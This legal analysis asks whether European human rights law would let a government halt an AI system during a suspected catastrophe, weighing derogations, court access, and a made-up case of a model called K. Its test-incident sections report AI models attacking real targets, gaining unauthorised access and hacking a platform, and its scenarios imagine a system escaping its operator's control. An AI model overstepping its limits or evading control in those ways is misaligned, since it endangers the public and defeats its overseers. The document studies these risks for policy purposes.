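The European Union recently treated a ban on certain AI systems as an ordinary restriction of this kind. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) prohibits, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Its preamble describes the ban as a justified interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, partly because providers of systems not intended for such material need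 only take "reasonable and adequate" precautions. This is the legislators' own view, and it concerns the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, not the Convention. The Charter's test is similar, but a narrow ban on a demonstrated harm is probably the easiest kind to defend.

Article 8 protects private life but allows interferences that have a basis in law and are necessary for aims such as national security, public safety or health. The effect on a person's life generally has to be serious enough for Article 8 to apply, so losing a convenient writing tool would probably not qualify. Someone with a disability who speaks through an AI system would have a much stronger complaint. A government might avoid that complaint by exempting such uses or giving people time to find a replacement.

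### The company's day in court

Article 6 gives everyone a right to have an independent court decide disputes about their civil rights. This normally covers a company's dispute about whether it may run its business. Article 6 does not list the aims for which a State may limit access to a court, but the Court allows limits that have a legitimate aim, are proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. In *Tre Traktörer*, Sweden won on the property complaint but lost under Article 6, because no court could review the decision to withdraw the licence. Armenia also lost under Article 6 in *Dareskizb*.

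Invoking national security does not remove the right of access to a court. In *Tinnelly & Sons Ltd and Others v United Kingdom* (1998), a company complained that it had lost a demolition contract in Northern Ireland because of religious discrimination. A minister certified that the contract had been refused for reasons of security or public order. The certificate was conclusive, so no tribunal could examine the complaint. The Court held that this disproportionately limited access to a court. A halt order that rested on a minister's unreviewable certificate would probably fail for the same reason.

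Article 6 does not oblige officials to hold a hearing before they act in an emergency. An EU product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), normally requires authorities to give a company at least ten working days to respond before they issue an order. If the matter is too urgent, they may act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. They must also state their exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge the order. Because the authority reviews its own order, the company would still need access to a court.

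### Where the ordinary articles would run out

If a government went much further than a reviewable shutdown, the ordinary articles might no longer permit its measures. A derogation under Article 15 might then make some difference, though often only a small one.

| Measure | Problem under the ordinary article | Could a derogation help? |
|---|---|---|
| No court may review the order, before or after | It destroys the essence of the right to a court | Perhaps for a short delay, but probably not for a complete exclusion |
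| A long closure without compensation | One company may bear an excessive share of the cost of protecting everyone | Not much, because the fair balance already takes the danger into account |
| A block on every chatbot and online writing tool | It silences millions of users who pose no danger | Not much, for the same reason |
| Detention of staff for days or weeks without charge | Article 5 has no ground that covers it | Yes, if the detention is strictly necessary and has safeguards |

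Compensation would become more important as a closure went on. A company can usually absorb the loss of a week's business, but a year's closure might ruin it, and by then the government would have had time to gather evidence and arrange payment. States can derogate from the right to property, as several did during the pandemic, but a derogation would not be a reason for one company to pay for the safety of a whole country.

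A derogation might do more to justify a delay in court proceedings. If the attack that led to the halt order had also disabled the courts' computer systems, a State could argue that the situation strictly required a delay of some weeks. The State would find it much harder to justify never holding a hearing, especially after *Pişkin v Turkey*, in which the Court held that the derogation did not excuse the national courts' failure to examine a dismissal properly.

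Detention is the clearest case of a measure that might need a derogation. Officials might want to hold engineers who could restart a system or move a copy of it abroad. Ordinary law already allows some of this. If disobeying a halt order is a crime, the police can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion of it. Article 5 also allows the State to detain a person to make them fulfil a specific legal obligation, which might cover an engineer who refused to hand over a password. In *S., V. and A. v Denmark* (2018), the Grand Chamber relaxed the Court's reading of Article 5 in *Lawless*. It accepted that the police could hold football supporters for several hours to prevent a fight, even if they did not intend to bring them before a judge.

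Without a derogation, a government could not detain innocent staff for two weeks because of what they knew. If it did derogate, the safeguards that were decisive in *Aksoy* would apply.

A government could probably order a data centre's staff to help shut it down without derogating. Article 4 prohibits forced labour, but its definition of the term excludes service that the State requires in an emergency threatening "the life or well-being of the community".

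### The duty to act on a known danger

A State can also breach the Convention by doing too little. Article 2, the right to life, requires a State to take appropriate steps to protect people from serious risks it knows or should know about.

In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case about a municipal rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul. Methane in the waste exploded on 28 April 1993, killing nine of the applicant's relatives. An expert report had warned of this danger almost two years earlier. The city council tried to have the report set aside, and in August 1992 it opposed a district mayor's request that a court temporarily close the tip.

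The Grand Chamber found a breach because authorities at several levels "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip. They had received the report by 27 May 1991, and specific safety rules already covered the danger. The Turkish government had objected that such a broad view of Article 2 could lead to a violation merely because someone lived near an airport or a nuclear power station. The Court answered that States must not bear an "impossible or disproportionate burden" and have wide latitude in difficult technical matters. But installing a gas-extraction system in time could have prevented the explosion without excessive cost.

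The evidence was less certain in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a European Court of Human Rights case. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in a part of Campania, in southern Italy, that is home to about 2.9 million people. Italy argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness.

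The Court did not require that proof. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and a parliamentary inquiry had reported rising cancer rates in 1996. Early studies had raised "credible prima facie concerns" about threats to life, though they had not established a direct link. In 2011 the United States Navy took precautions for its personnel in the area, although it had little information from the Italian authorities.

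Article 2 applies in such cases only if the risk is "real and imminent". The Court takes "real" to mean serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and "imminent" to mean close in both place and time. The applicants met this test because they had lived for years in municipalities that the State had listed as affected. Scientific uncertainty did not remove the State's duty, because investigating the risk is an important part of that duty, and a State could otherwise escape responsibility by failing to investigate it.

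Italy therefore had to assess the pollution, manage any danger it found, act against the dumping and warn residents in good time. It could choose its methods, but the Court found it had not acted with the necessary diligence. The Court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to put a comprehensive strategy in place. According to FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025), this was the first case in which the Court found that environmental pollution had breached the right to life.

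Together, these judgments suggest that a government could not ignore a credible warning about an AI system just because experts were uncertain. If its own testing institute reported that a system was likely to cause deaths, the government would probably have to investigate and act on any danger it confirmed. But Article 2 leaves the choice of measure open, so the government would not have to shut the system down if a security fix or restricted access would work.

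Extending the duty to AI may be difficult. Methane was already building up in Istanbul and toxic waste was already in the ground in Campania, whereas a test showing that a model could cause harm does not establish whether anyone will misuse the model or whether it will act dangerously by itself. A court might therefore not consider the risk sufficiently ascertainable. A campaign group might also struggle to bring the case. In *Cannavacciuolo* the Court rejected the complaints of several associations because the pollution had not directly affected them, and declined to apply the wider standing rule it had created for climate cases.

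The duty to protect life would help a government defend a halt order, since it is a strong reason to restrict property or speech. But *A and Others* shows that the duty would not allow detention outside Article 5.

### Powers over AI that already exist

The European Court of Human Rights repeats in its guide that a situation meets the emergency test only if the normal measures permitted by the Convention are "plainly inadequate". A government with a quick and effective ordinary power to stop an AI system would struggle to show this.

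A derogation would not necessarily help a government that lacks the power to order a halt, because derogating gives ministers no authority under domestic law. Parliament would still have to pass a law, and if that law satisfied the Convention's ordinary requirements, a derogation would add nothing. However, the Court accepted in *Domenjoud* that a gap in France's ordinary law supported its emergency measures, so a government that lacked a suitable law when an emergency arose might still be able to argue that the gap justified a derogation.

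In the European Union, the main source of such powers is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie products such as chatbots. Article 93 of the Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk across the EU if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk.

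The companies' duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can also make a company's own promises binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

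The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, also has powers over finished products. The European Commission's *Article 75* makes the Office solely responsible for most systems built by the same company as the underlying model, a change that Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates to 2 August 2026. The Office can use the product safety powers in the 2019 regulation, including the power to have a product withdrawn or made inoperable. A company that refuses to take corrective action may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

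These powers have important gaps in an emergency. If a national authority asks the AI Office to examine a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Article 93 refers to a model's availability on the market and does not expressly cover stopping a training run or shutting down copies the developer uses internally. The rules for high-risk AI systems do not start until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

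A member State might therefore want to act alone. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, criticise the AI Act's broad exemption for national security. They mainly fear that governments will use it to hide their own surveillance, but the exemption would also leave a State some room to order a shutdown on security grounds. They want judges to apply a limit that the EU's Court of Justice set in data retention cases, which required a threat to national security to be "genuine and present or foreseeable". It is unclear whether this limit extends to AI.

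The EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so it cannot derogate from the Convention. A company would have to challenge an AI Office order in the EU's own courts. A State that issued its own halt order would remain answerable to the European Court of Human Rights.

The United Kingdom is outside the EU, and its broadest existing power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to energy, money, communications or health services. An AI system that was about to disable the electricity grid would probably meet this test, even if the danger did not meet the stricter one in Article 15.

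The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur, and the need for regulations must be urgent. The government must also believe that existing law might be too slow or not effective enough. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation", but they must be proportionate to the danger and compatible with Convention rights. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones.

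A minister could thus probably halt a data centre for a month under an Act that Britain already has. The Act does not readily provide for preparation, such as NC12's duty to install shutdown equipment before anything goes wrong. Confiscation without compensation could also breach the right to property, even if the Act's list of powers covers it.

### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the EU had ratified it a month earlier. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to take effect (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). In June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention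 on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no date of entry into force for the EU.

Article 16 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not require a ban, and it covers particular uses of AI, not whole models. It would not give a minister power to order a shutdown, though a government could cite it as evidence that European States regard such bans as a legitimate option.

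Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities comply with international human rights law. A halt order made for national security reasons might therefore fall outside that treaty, but it would still have to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights.

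## Whether a suspected AI catastrophe would threaten the life of the nation

No court has applied the emergency test to an AI system, so any answer is an inference from cases about other dangers. The answer also depends on the basis for officials' suspicion, which could range from a researcher's forecast to a blackout in progress.

The *Greek case* supplies four criteria, some of which the Strasbourg Court has since loosened. The danger must be actual or imminent, though an attack that could come at any time is enough. It must affect the whole nation, though a crisis in one region can qualify. It must threaten organised life, and normal measures must be plainly inadequate. A court might apply them to four situations roughly like this:

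| Situation | Imminent? | National reach? | Threat to organised life? | Normal measures plainly inadequate? | Case for an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts forecast a risk of extinction over a decade | no | yes | yes | no, there is time to legislate | very weak |
| A model misbehaves in tests | not on that evidence alone | not shown | not shown | no | weak |
| A credible warning that a capable system is outside its operator's control | probably | depends on what the system can do | depends on what the system can do | depends on what officials need to do | arguable, and sometimes strong |
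| AI is causing power or payment systems to fail | yes | yes, if the failure is widespread | yes, if it lasts | for some measures | strong |

"Normal measures" are restrictions that the Convention allows without a derogation, whatever national law calls them. If a minister used the Civil Contingencies Act to close a data centre for a month, the closure would be an emergency measure in British law but could still be a normal measure under the Convention. The last criterion therefore depends partly on what response the danger requires. A danger might not meet it if switching off a data centre would be enough, but might meet it if officials also had to detain people without charge.

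### A forecast of extinction within a decade

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act in line with human goals and values, wrote that AI could kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he added (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned because he thought AI companies were moving too fast. Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low but was worried about later systems that might improve themselves.

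Extinction would affect the whole nation and end its organised life, so it would meet even Lord Hoffmann's test, which required a threat to the country's institutions or its existence as a community. Imminence is harder to show. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or a little under one in a thousand each month. If, as Hubinger expects, the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, the risk in the first month of a derogation made now would be lower still.

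A government could reply that even a tiny chance of extinction is intolerable, and that the Strasbourg Court did not say in *A and Others* how likely an attack had to be. But in 2001, unlike an AI system that does not exist, al-Qaeda could have attacked at any time. It had just killed thousands of people and had supporters in Britain.

The number is also open to challenge. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Judges would therefore have no way to check the figure, though the risk could still be large. They could examine Hubinger's reasons, which might well persuade a legislature, but those reasons concern where the technology is heading and do not describe a crisis that has begun or is imminent.

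A ten-year forecast also leaves time for ordinary legislation, which some people who share Hubinger's concern have asked for. Maxwell reports that more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter in July urging the US government to develop safeguards to slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, called for a multilateral treaty on superintelligent AI.

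### Misbehaviour in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident in July 2026 while testing how well several AI models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten of 122 runs of one exercise, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, according to AISI's October account (2026). AISI called the incident serious but found that it caused no real-world harm.

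The conditions were unusually permissive, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic uses in its general releases. A company could therefore argue that the incident is weak evidence about the model its customers use.

That argument is weaker than it looks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

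But a model exceeding its limits is not evidence of a national emergency. The July incident involved a small number of targets, and normal measures dealt with it. AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it, and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. However, that hour ran from the discovery, not from the model's first unauthorised action, so a system that hid its activity better might have had much longer to act.

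A government could also cite broader risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers, among other dangers, whether the company's own models might cause a catastrophe by acting in ways their developers did not intend (misalignment). According to one commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

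METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

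A government that derogated on this evidence would be relying on reviewers who had concluded that the risk was low. In the *Greek case*, the Communists may have had plans but did not have the weapons to carry them out. A model that would attack but cannot do much damage is in a similar position. The comparison will become less reassuring as models improve, because it depends on their limited abilities, which developers are working to expand. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment.

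A sign of such a change came in November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review covers the risk from AI systems that speed up AI research. It again accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give people time to prepare. Crossing it is a good reason to inspect a company or pass a law, but is little evidence of whether organised life is in danger now.

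### A capable system outside its operator's control

Suppose an intelligence agency has specific, credible information that a capable AI system is running where its operator cannot reach it, though it has not yet harmed anyone. Something a little like this has happened on a small scale. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, an AI development platform, during a test in an isolated environment. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the incident surprised OpenAI, which said in August that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

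A US Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing on AI agent incidents in September. In written evidence, Painter told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Judges would need the same information to decide whether a suspected AI catastrophe threatened the life of the nation.

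This situation is the closest of the four to *A and Others*. In that case, the fear of an attack rested on facts about an existing group, and a government could try to prove similar facts about an AI system:

- The system exists and is running outside its operator's control, and officials can identify it.
- It is able to disrupt services on which much of the country depends.
- It has attacked real targets before, in tests or elsewhere.
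- It appears to be preparing an attack, for example by collecting passwords for the electricity network or copying itself to other servers.

The first two facts are probably essential. A system that could do little damage would be a matter for the police or the company's engineers, even if nobody could find it. The other two would make the case much stronger, because they would help a court distinguish a system that could cause a disaster from one that seems likely to. With all four, a government would have a good argument that it faced an imminent danger. The situation would still differ from that of 2001, when al-Qaeda had already carried out an attack of the kind the British government feared. No AI system has yet caused harm on that scale, and the Strasbourg Court did not say whether the earlier attack was indispensable to its finding.

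The European Court of Human Rights quoted Lord Hope's view that al-Qaeda's network could have "a devastating effect on the functioning of the nation" when it addressed the threat to organised life. A government would have to explain which functions the AI system could damage and how. A system that could disable hospitals, banks and the government's own communications might come closer to meeting Lord Hoffmann's test than al-Qaeda did, because it would threaten institutions directly.

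The main obstacle to meeting this test is that normal measures may be enough. Officials could order a data centre to shut down, ask internet providers to block its traffic and warn the operators of essential services, probably all without derogating from the Convention. A government would have to show why these steps were plainly inadequate, perhaps because copies of the system were running in many places and the engineers who knew their locations refused to help.

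### Power or payments failing across the country

If an AI system is already causing electricity or payment networks to fail, officials do not have to predict the harm. The cause hardly matters for the emergency test, since a country without electricity is in the same danger whether a storm, a criminal gang or an AI system has disabled the grid. Officials could therefore declare an emergency before they knew who or what was responsible. But the cause would matter when a court asked whether the situation required officials to halt a particular AI system.

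The scale and duration of the failure matter more. If card payments stopped for an afternoon, people would be annoyed and some businesses would lose money. If nobody could receive wages or pay for food for two weeks, the organised life of the community would be under threat. The loss of online public services in Redcar and Cleveland was serious for residents, but they could carry on with most of their daily lives. In *Dareskizb*, the Court held that even a day of riots in which ten people died had not been shown to threaten the life of the nation.

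Recent practice supports treating a major infrastructure failure as an emergency. Moldova derogated in 2026 over a damaged power line. The Strasbourg Court has not ruled on any derogation based on an infrastructure failure, but its definition of an emergency does not mention violence, and in *Terheş* it had no doubt that the Covid-19 pandemic could seriously affect the functioning of the State. A long national blackout could probably do the same.

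Even here, much of the response might not need a derogation. The right to property leaves room for a government to ration electricity or limit cash withdrawals. But if the failure was severe enough to close the courts or make ordinary policing impossible, the government could much more easily show that normal measures were plainly inadequate.

### Whether a government has to wait for harm

The third situation is the most debatable, because the outcome depends on how far a court would extend paragraph 177 of *A and Others*, where the Strasbourg Court held that a State need not wait for disaster to strike before acting.

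Supporters of a wide reading could argue that this principle matters more for AI than it did for terrorism. A government can still derogate and respond after a bombing, even a terrible one. If an AI system could kill much of the population or take lasting control of essential infrastructure, the government might have no later chance to do so. A rule that required a disaster to happen first would then fail in the worst cases.

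However, this reasoning has no obvious limit. Nuclear war could also destroy a country within hours and has been possible for as long as the Convention has existed, but it would be strange to call that whole period an emergency. The emergencies that the Court has accepted all followed violence. When States derogated over the pandemic, people were already falling ill. On a narrow reading, a government can rely on Article 15 only after some harm of the feared kind has happened somewhere.

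The precedents show which emergencies governments have brought before the Court, but the Court has never held that other kinds are excluded, so they do not quite establish such a rule. Violence on another continent justified the British derogation of 2001, so a State can evidently rely on harm elsewhere. Someone who favours a wide reading could use the AI incidents of 2026 in the same way, but the attacks of 11 September killed thousands of people, whereas AISI's incident did no real harm.

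A more serious worry is that the emergency could become permanent. The risk could last as long as capable AI systems exist, and every new model might renew it. Supporters of a wide reading could cite the rule in *Baş* that the strict necessity test becomes more demanding as a danger fades. But after a year without incident, officials might be unable to tell whether the risk had fallen or just hadn't materialised yet.

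Judges deferred to governments on terrorism because governments were closer to events. On a wide reading of that deference, judges should be at least as cautious about second-guessing a government on a difficult new technology. With AI, however, a private company may be closer to events than the government, which would weaken the case for deference.

Paragraph 177 perhaps fits the other cases best if it is read as relaxing the timing requirement while still requiring an identifiable source of danger. A government could then act before any harm occurred, but it would have to point to a system that already exists and could cause a disaster at any time. This would include a capable system outside its operator's control, but not a forecast about future models or, usually, a model that misbehaves in tests while its developer can still switch it off. Requiring an identifiable source would also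 give the emergency a recognisable end, because officials could say when they had found and stopped the system.

Under the narrow reading, a government could still suspend a dangerous model or restrict who can use it, because the ordinary articles already allow this. It would mainly lose the ability to use measures such as detention without charge, and a ten-year forecast would be a poor reason for those anyway. The loss would matter most if officials had strong grounds to believe that a system had escaped control but could not yet prove what it was able to do.

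### Evidence that only the company has

In *Dareskizb* the Court required Armenia to prove its emergency with evidence, which could be difficult for a state whose evidence is secret. Secrecy mattered less for the British derogation of 2001, because SIAC, the special immigration tribunal, found the public evidence sufficient by itself. The British notice of derogation had also relied on well-known facts, including the several thousand deaths in the attacks of 11 September and two United Nations Security Council resolutions recognising the attacks as a threat to international peace.

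A warning about a hidden AI system would probably have much less public evidence behind it, so the government would have to rely more on secret material. The Strasbourg Court is willing to accept some secrecy, but in *A and Others* it held that a security-cleared advocate could not make up for the disadvantage to a detainee who knew only general accusations against him. That ruling was about individual detention, but a company might make a similar argument under Article 6 if a government told it only that its model was dangerous and refused to say why.

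An AI company may have most of the evidence about a suspected catastrophe, and the government may have to ask for it. This differs from the usual problem with secret evidence, which is that the State has it and the other side does not.

In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) reported that Anthropic did not give the UK's AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, before release in September 2026, the first time AISI had been left out. Later that month, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI either. According to Maxwell, the Cabinet Office said AISI was still working with AI companies and had recently tested OpenAI's most powerful model. But these companies are American, and a European government that depends on their cooperation may know less about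 a model than the United States does. A court would then have less reason to defer to that government.

Outside reviewers can fill part of this gap, though the terms of their access matter. METR's October review used only the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during the company's checks. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR much more non-public data and kept a right to redact it, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what was removed. A judge could put more trust in a review on the November terms, since readers would at least know what kind of information was missing.

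In the October review, examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A court that saw only the public report could therefore have underestimated the danger. In another case, the private evidence might show that a frightening incident was harmless.

Sometimes the company does not know either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. In August, while collecting material for METR, it discovered that it had missed some relevant records, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using its own model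 Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incident as serious.

All four incidents happened because a testing environment that should have been isolated was connected to the internet by mistake, and they do not show that a system had escaped. However, they show that a developer can take about seven months to discover what its model did, so a company's statement that it knows of no problem would be fairly weak evidence that there is none. A court might also want someone outside the company to check any search in which one of the company's own models did much of the reading.

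The company's interpretation of its evidence may also change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that statement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

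A court should treat company-held evidence differently depending on who provides or fails to provide it. If the developer itself warned the government that it had lost control of a model, the warning would be persuasive, because the company had a strong commercial reason to keep quiet. A similar warning from a competitor would need more checking. If a developer challenged a halt order but refused to hand over its records, judges could reasonably hold the refusal against it. They could not fairly hold the missing records against a hospital or a small business that used the model and had never had them.

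None of this would excuse a government from investigating. If it had only hours to act, a court would probably accept a decision based on incomplete evidence, as long as officials had made a serious attempt to obtain the rest. After several weeks, the lack of independent confirmation would begin to count against the government.

### What NC12 required and Article 15 does not

Under NC12, the shutdown power that Alex Sobel proposed, a minister would have needed reason to believe that an AI system had already helped to compromise a network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Article 15 requires only an actual or imminent emergency, whether or not a network has been compromised.

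The two tests would agree on the easier cases. A forecast of extinction involves no compromised network, so it would have failed NC12 as well as Article 15. AISI's July incident would probably have failed both, since it posed no catastrophic risk. An AI-driven failure of the electricity grid would normally meet both, if NC12 covered the system.

The Article 15 and NC12 tests could give different results for a system that had escaped its operator's control but had not yet attacked anything. A government might be able to show an imminent emergency under Article 15, while a minister with NC12 powers could not order a shutdown because no network had been compromised. But the Bill extends the cyber security rules to data centres, so a minister could argue that an AI system running out of control inside a data centre was itself an "operational compromise" of that centre's network. This is a plausible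 reading of the words, but a court might think Parliament had meant an attack or a breakdown. This argument would not help with an unreleased model in any case, because NC12 did not cover those.

A derogation gives ministers no new powers in national law, so the British government would have to get the powers for a halt order from the Civil Contingencies Act or a new law.

NC12 was also wider than Article 15 because it would have allowed a shutdown if an AI-related compromise was reasonably likely to cause significant harm to the country's intelligence capabilities. The loss of an important surveillance system could meet that condition without disrupting daily life, and a court would probably not consider such a loss a threat to the life of the nation.

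## How strict necessity would limit the breadth of a halt order

Even if a government can show that an AI system threatens the life of the nation and has given notice of a derogation, it must show that its halt order goes no further than the situation strictly requires. Limits on the order's breadth have to come from cases about other measures, including several about blocked websites.

### An invented case

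Everything in this example is made up, including the numbers.

At 6 a.m. on a Monday, an intelligence service learns that some copies of an AI model called K no longer respond to their developer's commands. These copies have broken into a supplier's network and collected passwords for the national electricity grid. K runs on 1,200 of the 20,000 servers in three data centres. The other 18,800 servers hold the records of 40 hospitals, process payments for two banks with 6 million customers, and serve many smaller businesses. About 400,000 people use K, and 3 million use the developer's four other models.

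Officials put the chance of a national blackout in the next three days at 10% if they do nothing. The grid operator needs 72 hours to replace its passwords and check its control systems. The government considers four orders:

| | Isolate K for 72 hours | Stop all the developer's models | Close the three data centres | Halt every AI system in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a blackout | 2% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
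| Milder alternative | none that works in time | isolate K | isolate K and search the other servers | isolate K |
| Who loses a service | 400,000 users | up to 3.4 million users | 40 hospitals, 6 million bank customers and others | almost everyone |
| Duration | until the grid is secure | unclear, as nobody suspects the other models | until engineers have searched 20,000 servers | no obvious end |
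| Court review | a judge can examine the evidence about K | needs evidence about each model | needs evidence about the effect on each main customer | too many affected parties to hear |
| Compensation | modest | larger, for models under no suspicion | very large | probably unaffordable |
| Would it probably survive? | yes | no, unless the models share K's fault | no, except perhaps for a few hours | no |

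These percentages help show how much protection each wider order adds and who bears the burden, but officials would rarely have such exact figures, and a court would not decide the case by arithmetic.

### Comparing the four orders

To isolate K, engineers would disconnect its 1,200 servers from every network but keep the data so that investigators could examine it. This would remove eight of the ten percentage points of risk. The government would still have to explain why it did not take a narrower measure, such as asking the developer to withdraw K, cutting off only the copies that had stopped responding, or relying on new passwords for the grid. Here it could answer that the developer has lost control of some copies, nobody can tell for certain which ones, and the new passwords will take three days.

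The order's length also has a reason, since the grid operator needs 72 hours. If the operator finished in 50, the government would have to end the order early or give a new reason for keeping it. A court would probably uphold this order even if K turned out to be harmless, because judges assess emergency measures mainly on what officials knew at the time.

Stopping the developer's other models has no measurable benefit. Coming from the same company is weak evidence that they share K's fault, though a minister might want to stop them because the company may have built them with the same methods. The order would be easier to defend if two of the models were modified versions of K, or if K had gained access to the system through which the developer updates all its products. The government could then include those models and give its reasons for each.

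Closing the data centres would also stop any copies of itself that K has hidden on other servers in the same buildings. This lowers the chance of a blackout from 2% to 1%, but three days without patient records or scans could also kill people. If a blackout would kill 1,000 people, the lower risk would save ten lives on average, and the closure might well kill more people than it saves. The closure becomes much easier to defend if a blackout would kill 100,000 people, because the lower risk would then save 1,000 lives on average.

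The scale of the feared disaster therefore affects how broad an order can be, but the government must still look for a narrower one. Engineers could search one data centre at a time, or move the hospitals to backup servers before closing anything. In *Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complete sealing of the Irish border because of its effect on the whole population. Closing a building that serves 6 million bank customers in order to stop 6% of its servers raises a similar problem.

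Of the four orders, a halt to every AI system would impose the greatest burden and give the least protection. Companies can only switch off the systems they know about, so a hidden copy of K would keep running. The grid operator and the banks would also lose the AI tools they use to detect intruders, which is why the estimated risk is higher than under simple isolation.

### Blocking Google Sites to reach one website

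The proposal to close three data centres resembles the blocking order at issue in the European Court of Human Rights case *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). In June 2009 a criminal court in Denizli ordered a block on one website hosted on Google Sites, a service on which anyone could build a website. The site's owner faced charges of insulting the memory of Turkey's founder, Atatürk. The next day the court extended the order to all of Google Sites, because the telecommunications authority said it had no other way to block the site, whose owner lived abroad and had no server certificate.

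Yıldırım, who had lost access to his own academic site, asked the court on 1 July to lift the block on his pages, and suggested that the authority block only the address of the offending site. The court refused twelve days later, again relying on the authority's advice. He still could not reach his site in April 2012, although as far as he knew the prosecution had ended more than a year earlier because nobody could identify the accused.

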